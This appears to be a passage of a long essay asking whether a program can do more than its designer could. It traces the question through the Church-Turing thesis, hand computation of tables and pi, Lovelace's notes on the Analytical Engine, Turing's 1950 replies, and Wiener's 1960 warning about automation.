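# Whether a program can do more than its designer could

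## The claim, and what "given enough time" can mean

People often claim that a program can do nothing its designer could not also do, given enough time. Their usual reason is that the designer wrote every rule the program follows, so the designer could have produced whatever the program produces. Ada Lovelace expressed a similar idea in the 1840s, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In the 1950s, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a chess machine could outplay its designer. People who accept the claim tend to allow one exception, for large calculations that a machine can finish but nobody could complete in a lifetime. Whether that is an exception, and whether it is the only one, depends on what "could" and "enough time" mean.

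A program is a finite list of definite instructions. Its output is the symbols those instructions produce from a given input, such as a number, a chess move, a proof, or a page of text. The designer is the person or team that writes the program or sets up the process that produces it. The second case matters for current AI because engineers set up a training process that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a language model a little at a time, rather than writing out those numbers themselves.

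Alan Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave a program with four instructions for marking a long strip of squares: print 0 and move one square right; move right again; print 1 and move right; move right again and go back to the first instruction. It prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end, with a blank square between digits. Anyone who can read the instructions can produce as much of this output as they have patience for. The best argument for the claim is that every program is like this one, only longer. A person can perform each step, and the rules fix which step comes next, so a person who starts from the same input and makes no mistakes must arrive at the same output.

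### The person with the rule book

Thousands of people in business, government and research once worked as "computers", doing calculations by rote. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began his explanation of digital computers with one of these clerks. The human computer follows fixed rules and has no authority to depart from them. The rules come in a book, which the employer changes for each new job, and the supply of paper is unlimited. Turing described a digital computer as a machine meant to carry out any operation that such a clerk could. Its store replaces the paper and the book, and its control unit makes sure the machine follows the instructions in the right order.

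That makes the claim nearly true by construction, since the machine imitates the clerk. It must still be shown that no step is too big for a person, and Turing had already addressed this in his 1936 paper by analysing how people calculate. A person computing on squared paper can take in only so many squares at a glance, can keep only a finite number of "states of mind" distinct, and can do the whole job by changing one symbol at a time. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. They have to tick off the digits, which turns one comparison into a series of smaller ones. Turing built his abstract machine, now called a Turing machine, out of steps of this size.

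In a variation on the argument, the person does one step at each sitting, leaves a note explaining how to go on, and forgets everything. The note and the symbols already on the paper are enough to continue. Turing imagined the same person returning, but the argument works equally well if someone else picks up the note, even generations later. People could therefore, in principle, complete a calculation that takes ten thousand years.

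This reasoning applies to anyone who can follow the rules, whether or not they wrote them. That helps the claim by extending it to programs that nobody wrote line by line, including the machines Turing wanted to allow for, whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate because they arrived at them by experiment. But the argument also proves more than people usually want. If the designer of a program "could" do what it does in this sense, then so could any patient twelve-year-old with a copy of the program, and the designer's knowledge and skill are irrelevant.

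### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

Defenders of the claim have a famous principle close at hand, the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s. It concerns what logicians call an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it meets four conditions:

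- it consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
- it produces the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes an error;
- a human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with only paper and pencil;
- it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can work out by an effective method.

The claim about designers requires that a person can do whatever a program can. This is easy to show, because a Turing machine's program is itself an effective method, which a person can work through without any insight. The Church-Turing thesis makes the converse claim, that people following rules can't do anything that programs can't. If it is right, anyone who outdoes every possible program must be doing something other than following rules. The evidence for the thesis is good, because several definitions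 of computability that looked quite different in 1936 turned out to pick out exactly the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample since. Turing thought, though, that arguments for the thesis must rest in the end on intuition.

The original thesis is about an idealised human computer, though it is easy to inflate into a claim about everything that happens in the physical world. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, separate it from several later theses about algorithms in general, efficiency and physics. Whether a Turing machine could calculate the behaviour of every physical system is an open question. They know of no evidence that the actual universe contains a system whose behaviour it couldn't calculate, but they consider it premature to conclude that there are none. Theorists have described devices that would go further than any Turing machine, such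 as a pair of computers that uses the slowing of time near a rotating black hole to obtain the result of an endless computation. If somebody built one, a person computing by hand could not reproduce everything it did, however long they had.

The computers in actual use don't raise this problem. Many of them update thousands of values at once, but a person can work out the new values one at a time and get the same result. Some programs use random numbers, which a person can generate by throwing a die. To match a particular run, the person can copy the numbers recorded from that run into the rule book.

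### Three meanings of "could"

So the claim is true if "could" refers to *capacity in principle*, meaning what a person could do with unlimited time and paper and no uncorrected errors. For example, the truth-table test in logic checks whether a formula is true under every combination of true and false for the statements in it. With three statements there are eight combinations, and the test takes a minute or two. With forty there are about 1.1 trillion. At ten seconds each, a person would need nearly 350,000 years, though the last combination would be no harder to check than the first.

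The idealisation assumes unlimited paper and perfect accuracy as well as unlimited time. Some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, and the same limit applies to paper. People also make mistakes. In a sample conversation in Turing's 1950 paper, somebody takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621 instead of 105721. A careful clerk who slips once in ten thousand steps will make about 100,000 slips in a billion steps, any of which may spoil everything after it. But if the clerk does each step three times and moves on only when all three results agree, the chance that even one slip gets through in the whole billion falls to about one in a thousand, provided the slips are independent. People tend to repeat their own mistakes, so different people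 should do the repetitions, but extra time can mostly make up for human error.

*Capacity in practice* is what a person or team could finish within working lifetimes, at human speed and with human error rates. It includes the three-statement truth table but not the forty-statement one. If a machine performs a billion steps in one second, a person who performs one step every ten seconds would need ten billion seconds, or about 317 years without sleep, to do the same work.

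A team could finish sooner if the work can be divided. If each person worked 2,000 hours a year for a forty-year career, 35 people could do what the machine does in one second. Matching an hour of the machine's work would take about 125,000 people the same forty years. If each step needs the result of the one before, extra people can only take shifts to keep the work going around the clock, and it still takes 317 years.

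Training a large AI model takes roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At ten seconds each, a person would need 10<sup>27</sup> seconds, or about 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> years, which is more than two billion times the age of the universe. If all eight billion people alive worked on it day and night, and the work divided perfectly, they would need about four billion years. Ten seconds is also optimistic, because many of these operations are multiplications of numbers several digits long, and the person in Turing's example took half a minute over one addition. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computers had improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. That is well above the factor of ten billion between a machine that does a billion steps a second and a clerk who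 takes ten seconds over each step.

None of this refutes the claim about capacity in principle, because 10<sup>26</sup> is still a finite number. No computation of any size could refute it, which is a reason to doubt that the claim tells us much. "Given enough time" also makes the comparison unequal, because the person gets unlimited time while the machine has to finish in a practical amount of time. In a 1952 BBC discussion with Turing, the mathematician Max Newman said he could write a routine in an hour or two that would make the Manchester computer analyse chess to the end and find the best move, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. He did not think this counted as solving the problem on the machine. If the machine has to finish in a reasonable time, it seems fair to require the same of the designer.

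People often mean more than speed when they say that somebody could have done something. *Capacity to find* is what a person could discover by their own judgement, without copying the machine's steps. Newman's other chess example in the same discussion shows how this differs from speed. In a two-move problem, White has a first move that forces checkmate on the second. Newman described a routine that picks a first move at random, works through all the consequences, and reports whether the move succeeds. Once it finds the right move, it changes its own instructions to try that move first next time. The person who wrote the routine need not know the solution. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, there are some 27,000 lines to check, which would take 75 hours at ten seconds a line, so the designer could get the answer by hand in a couple of working weeks. But only a good player who sees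 the move by looking at the board has found it in the sense meant here.

The restriction to one's own judgement is necessary because, without it, unlimited time would make this capacity trivial too. Turing showed in 1936 that a machine can list every provable formula of a standard system of logic. A person with endless time could do the same by rote, and would eventually write down any given theorem of the system. By contrast, Newman says that the ideas that occur to a reasonably good mathematician attacking a new problem are not random, and that one of the first few has a fair chance of succeeding.

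### Prediction and credit

Whether a program surprises its designer is a poor test of the claim, because producing an output and predicting it are different abilities, and a designer may have either without the other. The designer of a sorting program can promise that a list of a billion names will come out in alphabetical order, although sorting it by hand would take roughly 9,500 years. A designer may also be able to carry out every step of a program without knowing what the result will be. Turing thought people overlook this because they wrongly assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences. In the 1952 discussion, Turing added that one could in principle have predicted the odd things a computer does, but that this was usually too much trouble, and that anybody who predicted all of them might as well do without the computer.

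Turing proved in 1936 that there is also a harder limit. No general method can take the description of any machine and determine whether it will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Running the machine, or doing its steps by hand, will settle the question if a 0 appears. If none has appeared after a million years, one still might. This limits what a designer can foresee but not what a designer could do in principle, since a person with a pencil and enough time can reach every symbol the machine prints.

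Whether a program's makers deserve credit for all or only some of what it achieves is also a separate question from what they could have done themselves. The designer of an aeroplane deserves credit for its speed but cannot run that fast. A clerk who worked through Newman's chess routine by hand would produce the right move but deserve very little credit for the chess.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who also took part in the 1952 broadcast, granted that machines could do things for which a man would need thousands of lives. "But that old slow coach, man, is the one with the ideas", he said, adding "or so I think". This is more or less the old claim, with the usual exception that machines exceed their designers' capacity in practice when the work is calculation. The claim leaves open whether a machine can also exceed what its designers could finish or discover in work such as playing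 a game or proving a theorem, where much of the difficulty is knowing which steps are worth taking.

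## Calculation by hand and the machines that outran it, 1790s to 1949

Arithmetic was the first work in which people admitted that a machine could outdo its designer. Its rules are explicit enough for a set of wheels to carry out, and useful calculations can be very long. Eighteenth-century navigators, surveyors and astronomers depended on printed tables with tens of thousands of entries, and someone had to calculate each one. Planning a table took mathematical skill, but most of the labour was in carrying out the plan.

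The Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea, in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1842), divided mathematics into a part that follows fixed laws, which he thought machinery could take over, and a part that needs reasoning. In his view, earlier calculating machines had disappointed because a person had to keep stepping in to direct them, which introduced errors. He wanted "correctness in the results, united with economy of time". Half a century earlier, a French project had pursued both aims without machinery.

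### Logarithms made like pins

In 1793 the French government asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who ran its land survey, for new tables of trigonometric functions and of logarithms, which let people multiply large numbers by adding. The metric reform divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, which made the old trigonometric tables useless. The government also wanted the new tables to be a monument, with the logarithm of every whole number up to 200,000 to at least 14 decimal places. In an 1824 lecture, *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled realising that he would not live long enough to finish by the older methods. He said he then opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, found the passage on dividing the work in a pin factory, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

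Prony set up three groups. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and wrote these along the top of large ruled sheets. Seventy or eighty others, who needed to know only how to add and subtract, filled in the rest, each doing 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. By his count, at most 1 per cent of the numbers in the tables came from formulas, and the others came from addition and subtraction.

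The technique that made this possible is the method of differences. It is easiest to see with a simple formula, such as x² + x + 41:

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 12 | 2 |

The first difference is the amount to add to get the next value, and the second difference is the amount to add to get the next first difference. A worker who receives only the top row adds 2 to 41 to get 43, and adds 2 to 2 to get 4. Adding that 4 to 43 gives 47, and so on down the page. The worker never has to multiply, and doesn't need to know the formula or that its first forty values are all prime.

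The second difference here never changes. Every formula built from whole-number powers of x has a constant column like this, which is the third column of differences if the highest power is x³ and the fourth if it is x⁴. Logarithms don't follow such a formula exactly, but a formula of this kind can fit them very closely over a short stretch. Prony's adders therefore worked through 200 numbers at a time, then started again from a value that the second group had calculated directly.

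Even so, small errors in the starting numbers grow quickly. By the formula in Roegel's *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (2011), an error of one unit in the initial first difference becomes an error of 200 units in the logarithm after 200 rows, and the same error in the initial second difference becomes an error of 19,900. To allow for this, the calculators carried the logarithms to 14 places, the first differences to 16 and the second differences to 18.

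Roegel also went through the survey's payrolls and found a smaller operation than the one Prony described. Probably no more than 20 or 25 adders worked at once, from 1793 to about the middle of 1796. One of them, Louis Saget, asked for a raise in 1795, saying he could produce 200 logarithms a day. Roegel estimates that the whole job took roughly 8,000 working days, including a complete second copy as a check. At 300 days a year, that is about 27 years for one person, a long time but within a career. Prony's fear of dying before he finished therefore makes sense only for the older methods. His scheme divided the work and also made it much easier, which let people who could only add produce tables far faster than he could have alone.

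Prony noticed that the most accurate sheets came from the workers with, as he saw it, the most limited intelligence. If he was right, understanding the work did not help people do it accurately, which raised the question of whether a machine could replace them. In a letter of 1822 to the chemist Humphry Davy, Babbage described a small machine that tabulated x² + x + 41 by differences. In one trial it produced 44 digits a minute, and a friend copying down the results kept ahead of it until the numbers reached four digits. But the machine could keep up that pace for as long as needed, and few people could copy as quickly for many hours. Babbage reckoned that a full-sized version would have reduced Prony's staff from 96 to 12. The British government spent about £17,000 on this Difference Engine before abandoning it in 1842, according to a statement reprinted in *Babbage's Calculating Engines*.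 People continued to do long calculations by hand for another century.

### Shanks and the missing zero

William Shanks ran a boarding school in the north-east of England and calculated mathematical constants in his spare time. For pi, he used a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

The arctangent of a small number x is the sum of an endless series, x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 and so on. Every term is a routine division, and more terms give more digits. Brian Hayes calculated in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (American Scientist, 2014) that Shanks needed 506 terms for arctan(1/5) alone, each to 709 decimal places. Writing out the positive half of those terms as a single addition would take a sheet of paper two metres wide and a metre high.

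Shanks published 607 decimal places of pi in 1853 and 707 in 1873, but only the first 527 were right. He calculated all morning and spent the afternoon checking the results, according to Wikipedia's *William Shanks*, yet he left out a zero in one term, 1 divided by 497 × 5⁴⁹⁷. Hayes points out that this term is a repeating decimal, so Shanks had no arithmetic to do at that point and probably made the slip while copying digits. Machin's formula multiplies the arctangent by 16, which carried the mistake up to the 528th place of pi. Shanks made at least three more mistakes in the same stretch of work in the spring of 1853.

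The public accepted his figures "with unquestioning awe", as Time put it. The wrong digits stood for 92 years after they first appeared in print, and for 72 years after he published the full 707. D. F. Ferguson, an English mathematician, found the discrepancy in 1945 when he calculated pi from a different formula. In Smith, Wrench and Ferguson (1947), *A New Approximation to π*, he lists his procedure for each term of one of his series:

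1. Divide the previous power of 1/4 by 16 to get the next one.
2. Multiply the result by 4,096 and compare it with the power three places back.
3. Divide by the next odd number to get the term.
4. Multiply back and compare with the previous power.
5. Copy the term into the sum, then multiply the copied figures back as well.

Only the two divisions and the copying advance the calculation. The other operations are checks, and the last would have revealed Shanks's missing zero.

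In the United States, Levi Smith and John Wrench repeated the calculation with Machin's formula. Smith worked on the shorter of the two series from November 1940 to February 1944. They published 808 places, which agreed with all 710 that Ferguson had calculated. The first error in the printed value is at the 723rd place, which has a 3 instead of a 4. An independent calculation had confirmed Shanks's first 500 places by 1854, and his first error came 28 places later. In both cases, the people involved had checked their own work at length, but the errors began soon after the last digit that someone else had confirmed.

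### An answer that is easy to check

A long calculation is less fragile if there is a quick way to test the answer. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to a story the mathematician E. T. Bell later told, Cole gave his lecture to the American Mathematical Society without saying a word. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, multiplied the two factors together beside it, and sat down to applause. When Bell asked how long it had taken to find the factors, Cole answered "three years of Sundays". Bell liked a good story, so he may have embellished the details, but a patient person can check the arithmetic by hand in less than an hour. If the two numbers match, the factors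 are correct, whatever mistakes Cole made while looking for them.

The search itself was much harder. Any factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 134, and one more or one less than a multiple of 8. That still leaves 722,790 candidates up to and including the smaller factor. At five minutes per division, trying them all would take about 60,000 hours, or thirty years of full-time work. Three years of Sundays, at ten hours each, comes to about 1,560 hours. Cole therefore needed mathematical judgement as well as stamina, and he used further results about the remainders of square numbers to rule out candidates.

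### How errors accumulate

No test for the digits of pi is as quick as Cole's multiplication, so the reliability of each step matters a great deal. If each step independently has probability p of going wrong, the chance that n steps contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. A run of 100,000 steps is about a hundred days' work for one of Prony's adders. The careful clerk from earlier, who slips once in 10,000 steps, would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing it without a mistake.

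If the only check came at the end, this person would need about 22,000 attempts on average to get one right, which would take about 6,000 years at a thousand steps a day. A block of a thousand steps comes out right about 90 per cent of the time, so if each block were checked and the bad ones redone straight away, the whole job would take about 110 days, plus the time needed to prepare a hundred correct values to check against.

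Prony's system came close to this. A block of 200 logarithms took roughly a thousand additions, and the final result could be compared with a directly calculated value. The method of differences suits this kind of check because a slip usually spreads to every later row. If somebody filling in the table above writes 7 instead of 6 for the first difference at x = 2, the next value is too large by 1, the one after that by 2, and the value at x = 40 by 38, which makes it 1,719 instead of 1,681. Babbage planned to test each page from his engine in the same way, by comparing its last number with one calculated beforehand.

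Checking the work took a lot of time. Prony had every calculation done twice, Shanks spent his afternoons checking, and Ferguson used more operations to check his results than to calculate them.

Having different people repeat a calculation doesn't always help, either. Roegel found that the two manuscript copies of Prony's main tables nearly always contain the same errors, presumably because somebody compared the copies and made them agree. In one place, a worker seems to have hidden an error deliberately. Roegel also quotes the science writer Dionysius Lardner, who reported in 1834 that three or more of Prony's workers, calculating separately, had sometimes returned the same wrong number. Lardner's article should be read with some caution, since he wrote it with Babbage's help and *Automatic Computation* describes it as an extravagant defence of the engines. But copying, fatigue and awkward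 runs of digits can easily cause two people to make the same mistake.

### From ENIAC to 314 trillion digits

In 1949 ENIAC, an early electronic computer built for the US Army, calculated pi to 2,037 decimal places in a little under three days, according to Math Lair's *Chronology of Calculating π*. It used Machin's formula, as Shanks had. With this formula, doubling the number of digits doubles both the number of terms and the length of each term, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. By that measure, ENIAC did about eight times the work that Shanks's 707 places required.

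This was a huge gain in speed, but people could still have done the same calculation in practice. ProofWiki's *Definition:Pi/Historical Note/Modern Developments* records that Ferguson and Wrench reached 1,120 places in the same year. They had only desk calculators. ENIAC's result took a little over three times as much work, which a determined pair could probably have finished in a few more years.

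By 1961 Wrench had moved to an IBM 7090 computer, on which he and Daniel Shanks (no relation to William) calculated just over 100,000 places in less than nine hours. By the same rule, that is about 20,000 times the work of calculating 707 places. We can only guess how long William Shanks's calculation would have taken as a full-time job, but if it took one year, the 1961 calculation would have occupied 500 people for forty-year careers. A government could conceivably have organised that, though it is hard to imagine one doing so. No group of people could have calculated the later records by hand. *Pi-high computing achievement* (Guinness World Records, 2026) reports that the current record is 314 trillion digits, which a single server produced in nearly 110 days. A person writing one digit a second without stopping would need almost ten million years just to copy them out.

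Machines make errors too, so (1 − p)ⁿ also applies to them. At only a billion steps a second, a 110-day run contains about 10¹⁶ steps, so even a one-in-a-quadrillion fault rate would almost certainly spoil it. The software therefore needs its own checks. Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher* describes how y-cruncher, a program people use to set these records, can verify both the conversion of the result into decimal digits and the writing of those digits to disk, so that a single hardware or software fault can't go undetected. Shanks spent half his day checking, but these checks are practical for a computer because it can repeat a billion steps in a second.

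The people who set up these calculations still understood every step. ENIAC's programmers could have explained the purpose of any division in the run and redone it on paper. They could not have done them all in three days, or without mistakes, so the machine's advantage was speed and reliability. It added nothing to the mathematics, since Machin's formula was already 243 years old.

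## Does a machine only do what it is told? Lovelace to Samuel, 1836 to 1963

People were arguing about which kinds of work a machine could take over more than a century before ENIAC calculated pi. In April 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay about the Turk, a chess-playing automaton that was touring the United States. Baron Kempelen, a Hungarian nobleman, had built it in 1769. It was a figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a large wooden box with a chessboard on top. A person was hidden inside the box, but before each performance its later owner, Maelzel, opened the doors and held a candle behind the machinery to convince the audience that there was no room for one.

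In the essay, which Pollin (1997) reprints in full in *April 1836 (Texts)*, Poe compared the Turk with Babbage's calculating machine to try to prove that a mind controlled the Turk. He argued that in arithmetic and algebra each step follows necessarily from the one before, starting with the data, so it is easy to imagine wheels that go through the steps in order. But no chess move is determined by the previous one. Different spectators would advise different moves, and the uncertainty grows as the game goes on. Even if the machine's own movements were determinate, its opponent's "indeterminate will" would interrupt them. Poe thought this argument amounted to a mathematical demonstration.

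He was right about the Turk but wrong about chess. The rules of chess leave the choice of move open, but a program can contain a further rule that picks one. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of twelve, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always win by taking four minus whatever the opponent just took, which leaves eight matches, then four, then none. The opponent chooses freely at every turn, but a machine made of a few cogs could still win every game by going second, because each choice is input to its rule.

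Chess needs a much longer rule. In *Mechanical Turk (example)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) calls Poe's argument amazingly sophisticated for its era, because Poe identified how quickly the possible moves multiply, which is what makes chess hard to compute. He also calls the argument "still entirely wrong". Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, which branches into every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on. A machine with unlimited time could work through the whole tree, as Newman's chess routine would have done.

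### What the Analytical Engine was for

By 1835 Babbage was drawing up plans for a machine that could do more than his Difference Engine, which could only add. The Analytical Engine would hold a hundred numbers of up to 25 digits each in columns called the store, and would move them to a part called the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide them. Punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns on a Jacquard loom, would determine which operation came next and which columns it used. Babbage never finished the engine, but he lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and Menabrea wrote an article based on what he learned there. Lovelace translated the article into English in 1843 and added long notes, on which she worked closely with Babbage.

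Besides accuracy and speed, Menabrea expected the engine to bring "economy of intelligence". Babbage believed that it could multiply two twenty-digit numbers in three minutes. Doing this by hand takes 400 single-digit multiplications and nearly as many additions, which at ten seconds a step would take more than two hours. Educated people had to do much of this work, and Menabrea thought the prospect of a long, dry calculation discouraged the people who most needed time to think. With the engine, somebody would still have to prepare the formulas, but a workman could turn them into cards.

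Menabrea wrote that the engine could not interpret its results because it was "no thinking being". His example was a formula that equals pi when a number n in it is infinite. The engine could calculate the formula for any finite n, but it could not recognise that the value was pi when n was infinite. If somebody had foreseen this case, however, a card could put pi in the right column when it arose. The engine's limits therefore depended on what people had foreseen, because it could handle any difficulty that they had reduced to a rule.

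Menabrea also wrote that the engine had to exclude all trial and guesswork. This made ordinary long division a serious obstacle, because a person guesses the next digit and then tests it. Babbage had to devise a method that worked without guessing. In a footnote to her translation, Lovelace warned readers not to take this exclusion too strictly, because the engine could detect which of several possible situations had arisen and change its later steps accordingly. Programmers now call this a conditional branch, and a chess machine needs it to respond to an opponent.

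Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, used one in her most detailed example, a plan for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many mathematical formulas. She numbered them B₁, B₃, B₅ and so on, and calculated each from the earlier ones with this rule:

0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

The A's depend only on n. When n is 1, A₀ is −1/6 and there are no earlier Bernoulli numbers, so B₁ must be 1/6. When n is 2, A₀ is −3/10 and A₁ is 2, so B₃ is 3/10 − 2 × 1/6, or −1/30. When n is 3, the engine uses these two results to get B₅, which is 1/42. At the seventh operation it subtracts 1 from n. If the result is zero, B₁ is complete and the engine starts again with n = 2. Otherwise it continues to the next term. A person who knows the rule can have the engine calculate the fiftieth number in the sequence without knowing what that number is.

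Lovelace thought the important difference between Babbage's two machines was that the Difference Engine needed somebody to work out starting values for each table, while the Analytical Engine needed only the right sequence of operations. Writing the cards would take "a certain capital of analytical labour", but the same cards would then work for any numbers. To show how much labour this could save, she counted the steps needed to eliminate nine unknowns from ten equations. The job takes 330 rounds of the same three operations, two multiplications and a subtraction, and three cards used repeatedly could direct all of them.

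Lovelace also saw a gap between what people can calculate in principle and in practice. Some useful values, she wrote, were "practically almost unattainable" because of the time, labour and money they would take, and there might be others that nobody could ever calculate accurately by hand. As evidence, she cited several astronomers' calculations of the small corrections that describe the Moon's motion. Of about 295 corrections, their results matched exactly for only 101 and had opposite signs for 14. She granted that some of the disagreement might come from the astronomers' observations, which the engine could not correct. But she thought the more usual cause was errors of calculation, which the engine could remove.

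### What Lovelace denied

Lovelace's most famous remark comes at the start of her final note, where she warns against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She says people tend to overrate a new thing, then undervalue it when it disappoints them. The engine, she writes, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She adds that it can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate mathematical relations or truths, and that its purpose is to help people use what they already know.

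Lovelace's sentence about giving orders does not contain the word "only", which later writers put at the centre of the claim. On her account, people must know how to order the work, but they need not know the result. In the same notes, she suggested that if somebody expressed the relations between musical sounds as suitable rules, the engine might compose elaborate pieces "of any degree of complexity or extent". She did not require the author of the rules to be able to imagine the pieces first. So Lovelace allowed that the engine could exceed its designer's capacity in practice, but she denied it something close to the ability to see which relations hold, or are worth looking for, before anyone has laid down a method.

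One of Lovelace's examples weakens that distinction. She wrote that people could invent arbitrary laws for a series and use the engine to compute numbers they might never have thought of looking for. She dismissed this as hardly more than a "philosophical amusement". But mathematicians find conjectures by generating numbers and looking for patterns in them, and they don't know in advance what they will find.

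Lovelace also predicted that the engine would affect mathematics indirectly. People have to look at formulas afresh to arrange them for a machine, and she expected this to leave the subjects "thrown into new lights, and more profoundly investigated". She called this somewhat speculative, but an earlier note contains a good example. In x³, the number 3 is an instruction to multiply three x's together. Mathematicians were used to one symbol being a quantity in one place and an instruction in another, and Lovelace thought this had caused a good deal of confusion. The engine kept numbers that stood for operations apart from numbers that stood for quantities, so anyone preparing work for it had to make the distinction.

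Comparing a program with its designer is complicated because the designer may come to understand the problem better while writing the program. Before writing it, the designer may have been unable to do what the program does, but may be able to do it afterwards.

### Hartree, Turing and surprise

The physicist Douglas Hartree turned Lovelace's remark into a more general warning. In a letter to *The Times* in November 1946, he objected to the phrase "electronic brain" because the new machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". He thought the people who set up a calculation did all the thinking beforehand. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) describes how he strengthened his case in a 1949 book by quoting Lovelace, whose work no other twentieth-century computer pioneer seems to have acknowledged until then.

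Hartree's description fits ENIAC's calculation of pi well, since people had planned every division before the machine started. But he added in the book that Lovelace's words did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn through something like a conditioned reflex, and he called the possibility a stimulating question.

Turing agreed with Hartree in 1950, in the paper that introduced what people now call the Turing test. He said that Lovelace had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could think for itself, but that this didn't prove it couldn't. The engine was a universal computer, so if any machine that works in separate steps can think for itself, the engine could have imitated that machine, given the right program and enough storage and speed. Turing's argument doesn't show that a machine can think for itself, but it does show that inspecting the engine's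 mechanism can't settle the question, because the answer depends on the program.

Turing then considered other versions of the objection. One was that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked how anybody could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. He thought a better version was that a machine can never take us by surprise, since a person can check that, and he replied that machines frequently surprised him.

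His explanation rather undermines the reply. He said machines surprised him largely because he did not calculate carefully enough what they would do. He might assume that two voltages were the same, forget that he had assumed it, and be astonished by the result. Such surprises show only that the designer calculated hastily. A program can also surprise its designer because it contains a mistake or makes random choices.

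Another of Turing's examples shows that a program could go on surprising people indefinitely without originating anything, at least in Lovelace's sense. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. If someone typed in a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. Trying all 10<sup>16</sup> numbers at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. Yet Turing had written every instruction himself and could have worked out any single reply on paper.

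Surprise refutes the idea that a designer already knows whatever the program will produce. People don't see every consequence of what they know, and Turing thought that those who forget this also see no value in working them out. A more careful person could have avoided the surprise about the voltage, but care doesn't help when the prediction takes more calculation than anyone can finish. Even then, the critic can reply that the instructions already implied the result.

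### Teaching instead of telling

Turing's better answer was to change how the machine gets its instructions. He estimated that sixty people could perhaps write a program to imitate an adult mind if they worked steadily for fifty years and threw nothing away. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed writing a much simpler program to imitate a child's mind, and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, which depends on random changes, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a suitable change.

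Part of the machine's education could consist of rewards and punishments. The machine would be less likely to repeat what it had done just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what had led to a reward. Turing pointed out that a teacher can convey little this way because, roughly speaking, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage to do well in his imitation game. A teacher giving one reward or punishment every ten seconds would need about 317 years to supply that much information. So Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language. He taught one child machine a few things himself, but he didn't count the experiment as a real success.

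Turing expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, since rules that completely describe how the machine will react, whatever happens to it, can't change. He agreed that those rules stay fixed, but explained that learning changes other, less important rules, which have only temporary authority. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can keep changing the laws while the procedure for making them stays the same.

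Turing's answer concedes that a clerk with the original rule book and a full record of the lessons could reproduce everything the educated machine did, so the critic's claim about capacity in principle still holds. But the designer has told the machine much less. Much of what it does comes from the teaching and from its own trials, and the designer may never see all of it. Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In an ordinary calculation, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Hartree's idea that people do all the thinking beforehand depends on the programmer having that picture.

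### Wiener and Samuel

In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. Wiener was known for *Cybernetics*, his book about control and communication in animals and machines. The lecture appeared in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them dangerous as well as useful.

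He thought it might well be impossible in principle to build a machine whose behaviour people could never understand, but he worried about how long understanding would take. A machine may finish its task long before anybody understands how it is doing it, and by then criticism is useless. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver has had time to react.

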